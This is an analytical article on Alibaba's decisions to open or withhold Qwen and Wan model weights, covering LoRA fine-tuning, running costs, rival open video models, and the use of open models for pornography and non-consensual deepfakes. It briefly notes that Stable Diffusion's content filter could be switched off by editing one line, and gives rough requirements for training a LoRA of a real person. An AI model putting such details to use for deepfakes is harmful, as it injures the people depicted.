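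Alibaba also gained publicity. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in mid-August that Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Most of those downloads must have been of models other than Qwen3.8-Max, which had been available for only three days. Hugging Face, in a report, called Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt.

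Three months later Alibaba withheld its best language model again. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the new flagship had 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model with public weights, although the article's summary contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, but Stan doesn't report that Alibaba cited safety as a reason for withholding the weights.

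Alibaba cut its price by a quarter when it went from an open flagship model back to a closed one, perhaps because customers could choose from so many other models. A million output tokens cost $7.50 with the closed Qwen3.7-Max, $6 with the open Qwen3.8-Max and $4.50 with the closed Qwen4-Max.

At the launch of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba said it would soon release smaller versions of the series, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* specified that these small and medium-sized models would be open. On 4 December, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of a 35-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. The model accepts text, images and video but, unlike Qwen-Image and Wan, doesn't generate images or video. Hugging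 Face published a post about the release the same day, merve and Yakefu's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026).

### Closure, split or delay

Alibaba may have stopped publishing weights for good, or it may sell its best models and give away smaller ones. It may also publish the same models later, after a period in which only paying customers can use them.

For language models, the best explanation is a split, with Alibaba withholding larger models and publishing smaller ones. It withheld Qwen3.6-Plus and published smaller Qwen3.6 models within three weeks, then did the same with Qwen4. These releases rule out a complete closure. A delay explains only Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba held back for nine days after announcing the delay in advance. Alibaba made no such announcement for Qwen4-Max. Its weights could still appear, since the model was less than three weeks old in early December, but nothing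 suggests that they will.

Qwen3.8-Max also shows that the split isn't a fixed rule. Alibaba's flagships were closed in May, but by August it had opened Qwen3.8-Max because it saw a competitive advantage. By November it had closed the next flagship, Qwen4-Max. Forecasts based on a single launch were therefore unreliable.

The release of Qwen-Image-2.1 fits a mixture of split and delay. Alibaba released the weights only once the newer Qwen-Image-3.0 was on sale, and under a licence that still lets it charge the customers most likely to pay. This would be a sensible policy, but one release doesn't show that Alibaba will do the same with 3.0. Wan2.7-Image doesn't fit this pattern, because its weights were still unavailable eight months after launch.

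The best explanation so far for the main video models is that Alibaba intends to keep them closed. More than fourteen months after Wan 2.5 came out, Alibaba still seems to have published no weights for it or any later main version. That is already twice as long as the wait between Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.1. Alibaba also hasn't released a small version of Wan 2.7 or 3.0, although the pattern in language models suggests it would. The video weights it published in 2026 were for dance and character animation, so it has split its video models into open and closed by task instead of size.

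Alibaba may treat video differently because it would lose more sales by releasing a video model's weights. Wan 2.2 runs on a single powerful graphics card. If Wan 2.7 is about the same size, fal, Civitai and dozens of similar companies could run it themselves and stop paying Alibaba, whereas few of them could run Qwen3.8-Max. But this wouldn't explain why Alibaba hasn't released a small, weaker version to attract users to the paid one, as it does with language models.

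Competition may explain the rest. Several of Alibaba's Chinese competitors in language models release their weights, and Lv's account of Qwen3.8-Max suggests that Alibaba responds to them. In video, ByteDance's Seedance is closed, so Alibaba has had less to lose by withholding its own weights. That could change now that MiniMax has published the weights of its H3 video model.

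## What changes when weights are withheld

Withholding the weights limits what customers can do with a model. It also lets the company that runs the model refuse requests and ban users, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. This matters for Wan because people were using it to make pornography within about a day of its first open release.

### How a LoRA changes a model

Hobbyists usually adapt an image or video model by training a LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft as a cheap way to adapt large language models. A neural network consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix $W$. LoRA training leaves $W$ frozen and adds a correction:

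$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W'$ is the adapted matrix. $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and the constant $\alpha$ helps set the strength of the correction. At the start, $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ contains only zeros, so the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only $A$ and $B$.

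A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a realistic size for a model with 14 billion parameters, contains about 26.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ each have 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers, so training adjusts 163,840 numbers, about 0.6% as many as in the full matrix. A higher rank lets the LoRA learn more complicated changes but makes the file larger.

Hu and colleagues tried LoRA on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used a rank of 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In their tests on language models, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, and sometimes better.

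The 350 gigabytes that training still required were mostly GPT-3's own weights, because LoRA needs $W$. Training runs each example through the whole network, measures the error, and works backwards through the frozen matrices to find out how $A$ and $B$ should change. An API customer who receives only a finished clip can't do this. After training, the model can use $BA$ only in combination with $W$, so the 35-megabyte file is useless on its own. The file is also made for one particular $W$, so a LoRA trained on Wan 2.2 would probably work badly with Wan 2.7, if it worked at all, even if Alibaba let customers load it.

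In August 2026, Wan-AI's Hugging Face page for the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 model listed 77 fine-tunes, 18 adapters (the category that includes LoRAs) and 5 quantizations. These counts seriously understate what people have built on Wan, because they cover only one of several models and leave out everything on Civitai. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten popular families of open video models. Wan accounted for 41% of the search results for non-explicit models on Civitai and a site that archives its files, and for 91% of the non-explicit videos on Civitai itself.

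### Fine-tuning a closed model

Alibaba has the weights of its closed models, so it can train them for customers. In March 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model training and deployment pricing* listed this service for the image-to-video versions of Wan 2.5 and 2.6. In its worked example, a customer trains Wan 2.5 on two short clips, with 400 passes over each, and pays $9.36. The same job would cost about $15 with Wan 2.6. To use the trained model, the customer has to deploy it through Alibaba.

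When weights are withheld, adaptation is therefore still possible, but only through Alibaba, which chooses which models customers can train, what material they may use, and how long the result stays available. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for two dated versions of Wan 2.7's text-to-video model, from April and June 2026, so customers apparently can't train it to make a certain kind of video from text alone. The March price list covers only image-to-video, so the lack of support doesn't prove that Alibaba dropped the service for the new generation.

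### Paying per clip or buying a graphics card

According to Atlas Cloud, Alibaba charges ¥0.3 per second for Wan 3.0 at 480p, ¥0.6 at 720p and ¥1.2 at 1080p. It charges the same ¥0.6 for Wan 2.7 at 720p in Beijing. A five-second 720p clip therefore costs ¥3. Customers elsewhere pay a little more before discounts. DataNorth's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0 video model* lists a price of $0.10 per second at 720p, or $0.50 for the clip, and a 30% discount at the time.

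A hobbyist could instead buy a graphics card for ¥15,000, an assumed price for one with the 24 gigabytes of memory that the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 model requires. The card would pay for itself after 15,000 ÷ 3 = 5,000 clips. Wan-AI gives an upper figure of nine minutes per clip on a consumer card, which The Decoder identifies as one like the RTX 4090. At that speed, 5,000 clips take 750 hours, or about a month of running day and night. A computer drawing 600 watts would use 450 kilowatt-hours in that time, adding only a few hundred yuan at ordinary Chinese electricity prices.

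However, Wan 3.0 makes clips with sound that can last 30 seconds, while the 5-billion-parameter model makes short silent clips and is the weakest of the Wan 2.2 releases. If one clip in three is usable from either model, the rate Atlas Cloud assumes for a difficult scene, each usable clip costs ¥9 from Alibaba or takes 27 minutes on the card. The card still pays for itself after 5,000 attempts. But if only one in six of the smaller model's clips is usable, it has to make 10,000 clips to replace ¥15,000 worth of Wan 3.0, which takes 1,500 hours.

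A fairer comparison is between the card and a rented copy of an open model. Atlas Cloud charges $0.03 per second for Wan 2.2 at 720p, so a five-second clip costs $0.15, or roughly ¥1. At that price, buying the card saves money only after about 14,500 clips and nearly 2,200 hours. Atlas Cloud's starting price for Wan 2.7 is more than three times as high. Part of the difference is that Wan 2.7 is newer and better, but competition also keeps the price of Wan 2.2 down, because any company can offer it without paying Alibaba. Open weights can therefore benefit people who never download a model.

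The larger Wan 2.2 models are harder to run at home because they call for 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. If the card runs out, Wan-AI suggests moving parts of the model to the computer's main memory. Quantizing the model to one byte per parameter also helps, because each of its two 14-billion-parameter experts then takes up about 14 gigabytes and only one has to be on the card at a time. A patient hobbyist can therefore run a quantized version on a 24-gigabyte card, but the nine-minute figure doesn't apply to that version.

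For most people, then, saving money is a weak reason to want the weights of Wan 3.0, but it is a good one for a studio that makes thousands of clips a month or someone who already owns a suitable graphics card.

### Open alternatives to Wan

Wan 2.2 was no longer the best open video model by late 2026. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported on 13 November that at least one open-weight model was among the top three in Artificial Analysis's ranking, which is based on blind votes between pairs of clips. Closed models had dominated a year earlier.

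LTX-2.5, from the Israeli company Lightricks, is probably the closest replacement for the Wan models that Alibaba has withheld. Lightricks published the weights on 11 August 2026, according to Atlas Cloud, five days after the Wan 3.0 beta opened. The model has 22 billion parameters, generates picture and sound together, and can produce video in 4K. gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026) adds that the model can make a sequence of connected shots in one go and edit real footage. Commercial use is free for organisations with less than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, so the licence is stricter than Wan 2.2's but looser than Qwen-Image-2.1's.

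LTX-2.5 can also be very fast on the right machine. *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026) describes running it on half of an Amazon server built for AI, where a ten-second clip with sound took 22 to 23 seconds to generate. Few hobbyists have access to such a server, but a company that rents one can offer the model to its own customers without asking Lightricks to run it.

MiniMax H3, the Chinese model that Civitai runs from public weights, is another strong option, and other companies have started to build on it. gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a model that Pika, an American video company, released on 29 October. Pika made it by further training a model called H3, presumably MiniMax's. It needs only six passes to make a clip with sound and accepts up to 12 reference inputs. The downloadable version works at 480p or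 768p, and Pika sells higher resolutions through its API. Pika could not have made or released an equivalent based on Wan 2.7 without a deal with Alibaba.

The most capable candidate, MAGI-2, isn't open yet. The Chinese start-up Sand.ai launched it on 25 November. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reported that it had reached first place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking. A 30-second 1080p clip costs ¥15, compared with ¥36 for Wan 3.0. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) describes an early test in which the model turned a video-game screenshot into a continuous 30-second car chase with almost no serious faults.

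Sand.ai said it planned to publish MAGI-2's weights as soon as possible, but it had not done so as of 26 November. The model has 480 billion parameters, which take up 960 gigabytes at two bytes each, enough to fill twelve 80-gigabyte cards. Even if Sand.ai publishes the weights, most people will have to rent access to the model, but they would have a choice of companies to rent from.

### Pornography and deepfakes made with open models

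In February 2025, 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported that hobbyists who make AI pornography had adopted Wan 2.1 about 24 hours after its release and had already shared dozens of short videos. Members of a Telegram channel for non-consensual pornography of real people were also discussing the model excitedly, and one wrote that the first LoRA made for it depicted a sex act. The finished videos 404 Media found came from the hobbyists, so its report is good evidence that people used Wan for pornography within a day, but not that they had made videos of real people that quickly.

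Kamachee and colleagues compared the ten model families over a later period, on Reddit as well as Civitai and the archive, and counted explicit results separately. Wan accounted for 62% of the explicit models on Civitai and the archive, and 41% of the others. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan accounted for 40% of the results in explicit forums and 16% in general ones.

Among finished videos on Civitai, however, Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit ones and 91% of the rest. By this measure, nearly everyone on Civitai used Wan to make videos, and it wasn't especially popular for pornography. The figures also don't separate invented people from real ones. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for explicit content in general is a reasonable guide to its use for abuse, which is plausible but hard to check.

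The best count of models made to imitate real people is from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every Civitai model whose creator had tagged it "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four in five were LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

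They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular models based on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open image models, to see which ones targeted an identifiable person. About 2,100 did, and 96% of those depicted women. Nearly all were on Civitai, with just under 200 on Hugging Face. According to instructions that creators shared, making a LoRA of a particular person took as few as 20 pictures, a 24-gigabyte graphics card and about 15 minutes.

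Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they counted tools, not deepfakes. Many of the pictures people made with these tools may have been harmless. But 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and some creators said in their descriptions that they had trained the model on explicit pictures. Creators also had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, since Civitai banned sexual images of real people.

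The study's data end in December 2024, before Alibaba released Wan 2.1 or Qwen-Image, so none of these models can be Alibaba's. The study is still relevant to Alibaba's models because the method is the same. It also suggests that a better open model can make the problem worse. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

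### What a host can control

A company that runs a closed model sees every request. It can reject a prompt that names a real person, check an uploaded photograph, and scan the finished clip before the customer receives it. It can keep records that link a clip to an account, ban the account, and help the police if they ask. If people find a way around the filters, the company can change the model for everyone at once or withdraw it. When Civitai forwards a request for Wan 2.7 to its supplier, at least two companies can refuse it.

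OpenAI did much of this with DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. It removed explicit pictures from the training data, filtered prompts and results, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still produced some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals without consent. Stable Diffusion, released a few months later with open weights, became one of the main tools for making such images. It also had a filter for explicit content, but users could turn it off by editing a line of code.

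A company that hosts a model can control how people use it, but only if it wants to. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a Brown University study of the technologies behind such images, lists closed models from xAI, Google and OpenAI among those people have misused. xAI's Grok is the worst example. In late December 2025, users of the social network X used it to make sexualised images of women and girls, at a peak rate of up to 7,751 an hour, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Abuse on that scale was possible because Grok was easy to use and built into a large social network, whereas someone who wants to run Wan 2.2 at home needs expensive hardware and some skill.

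A closed model with weak filters can therefore do more harm than an open one. But xAI could stop the abuse by changing its own service, which Alibaba can't do for Wan 2.1 or 2.2. On the download pages, Alibaba forbids users to share content that breaks the law or harms people, but it has no way to find out who does.

### Civitai's rules and the copies that survived them

People usually download models from a site such as Civitai rather than directly from Alibaba, and the site can remove a model from its library. When Hawkins and colleagues studied its rules, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. A creator could upload a LoRA of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed. Civitai enforced its rule about children much better, and the researchers found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of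 minors.

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025. It first banned several kinds of sexual content, such as incest, and stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. A rival site, Tensor.Art, later restricted pornographic and celebrity models and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

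These rules cover what people make from Alibaba's open weights. Someone who trains a Wan 2.2 LoRA on a neighbour's photographs can no longer offer it on Civitai, whether or not the sample clips are explicit, but can still use it at home or send it to friends. Civitai still hosts many explicit models that don't depict a particular real person.

The ban also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Civitai gave creators a short period before it removed their models, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save as many as they could. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests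 to remove them.

The ban probably still helped. Five thousand models is a small part of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier, though the two sets may not match exactly and other archives exist. Someone looking for a model of a particular woman now has to know where to search, and may not find one. But that person can still train a new LoRA, because the ban doesn't affect the underlying models.

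### The case for open weights

The Wan team argued for openness in its 2025 technical report, hoping that open models would help people who work with AI video develop new uses and give universities good models to study. Alibaba has not retracted either argument, and both apply equally to Wan 3.0.

Privacy is one reason to run a model on your own computers. A film company may not want to send scenes from an unreleased film to Alibaba, and a hospital may not be allowed to share pictures of patients. With a downloaded model, the material never has to leave the building. Users also don't have to worry that a filter will refuse a legitimate request, such as one for a war scene or a medical illustration.

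Research is easier to repeat with a fixed set of weights. If a team publishes its prompts, settings and random starting noise, other researchers can produce practically the same clips years later and check the conclusions. Alibaba sells dated versions of Wan 2.7, so a customer can still request the April model after a newer one comes out, but only for as long as Alibaba offers it. OpenAI has shut down its Sora 2 API, so nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used the model. No one can withdraw Wan 2.2 in this way, because thousands of people have copies.

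Outsiders can also examine an open model much more thoroughly. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a little fine-tuning can make a supposedly safe model produce abusive material. None of the ten developers they studied reported doing so. With the weights, independent researchers can run that test themselves, or try to remove a dangerous ability and see whether it returns. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that prevented an image model from relearning explicit content through up to 2,500 steps of further training. With a closed model, researchers can only send requests and study the results, unless the owner gives them special access.

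The same features also help people who want to do harm. A model that keeps a film company's footage private also hides what a man does with pictures of his former girlfriend, and no provider can stop him by retiring the model.

### Safer ways to release a model

Instead of withholding the weights, a developer can remove explicit material from the training data, so that the model learns little about it and is harder to use for pornography on release. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit pictures made with each version, they found at least 179,000 results for version 1, 128 for version 2, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a later version that seems to have had less filtering.

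Some of this difference must be due to popularity, because users complained about version 2 and many abandoned it. That reaction might also make a developer hesitate to filter strictly. Still, the filtering was meant to produce a model that people find useless for pornography. A determined user could have added the ability by fine-tuning, but few seem to have done so.

Alibaba also says it filtered Wan 2.1's training data, but its technical report has only one sentence about this. It didn't answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. Given how quickly people used the model for pornography, the filter can't have been very effective. Alibaba could use a stricter one for a future open version and have outsiders test the model before it releases the weights. It could also offer the model through its API first, see how people misuse it, and fix the worst problems before publishing the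 weights.

Withholding the newer Wan models probably prevents some abuse. The closed versions can copy a person's voice as well as their appearance, and nobody can train them privately to imitate a particular woman. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such measures still help when other open models exist, because extra effort and worse results put some people off. But the benefit is smaller than it would have been in 2025, because Wan 2.2 is still available and LTX-2.5 now offers open weights with sound.

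There is no evidence that Alibaba withheld the weights to prevent misuse, and one of its other releases makes that motive seem unlikely. In August 2026 it published the weights of Wan-Animate-2, which can animate a photograph of a real person. If Alibaba were mainly worried about deepfakes, it would have had good reason to withhold those weights too.
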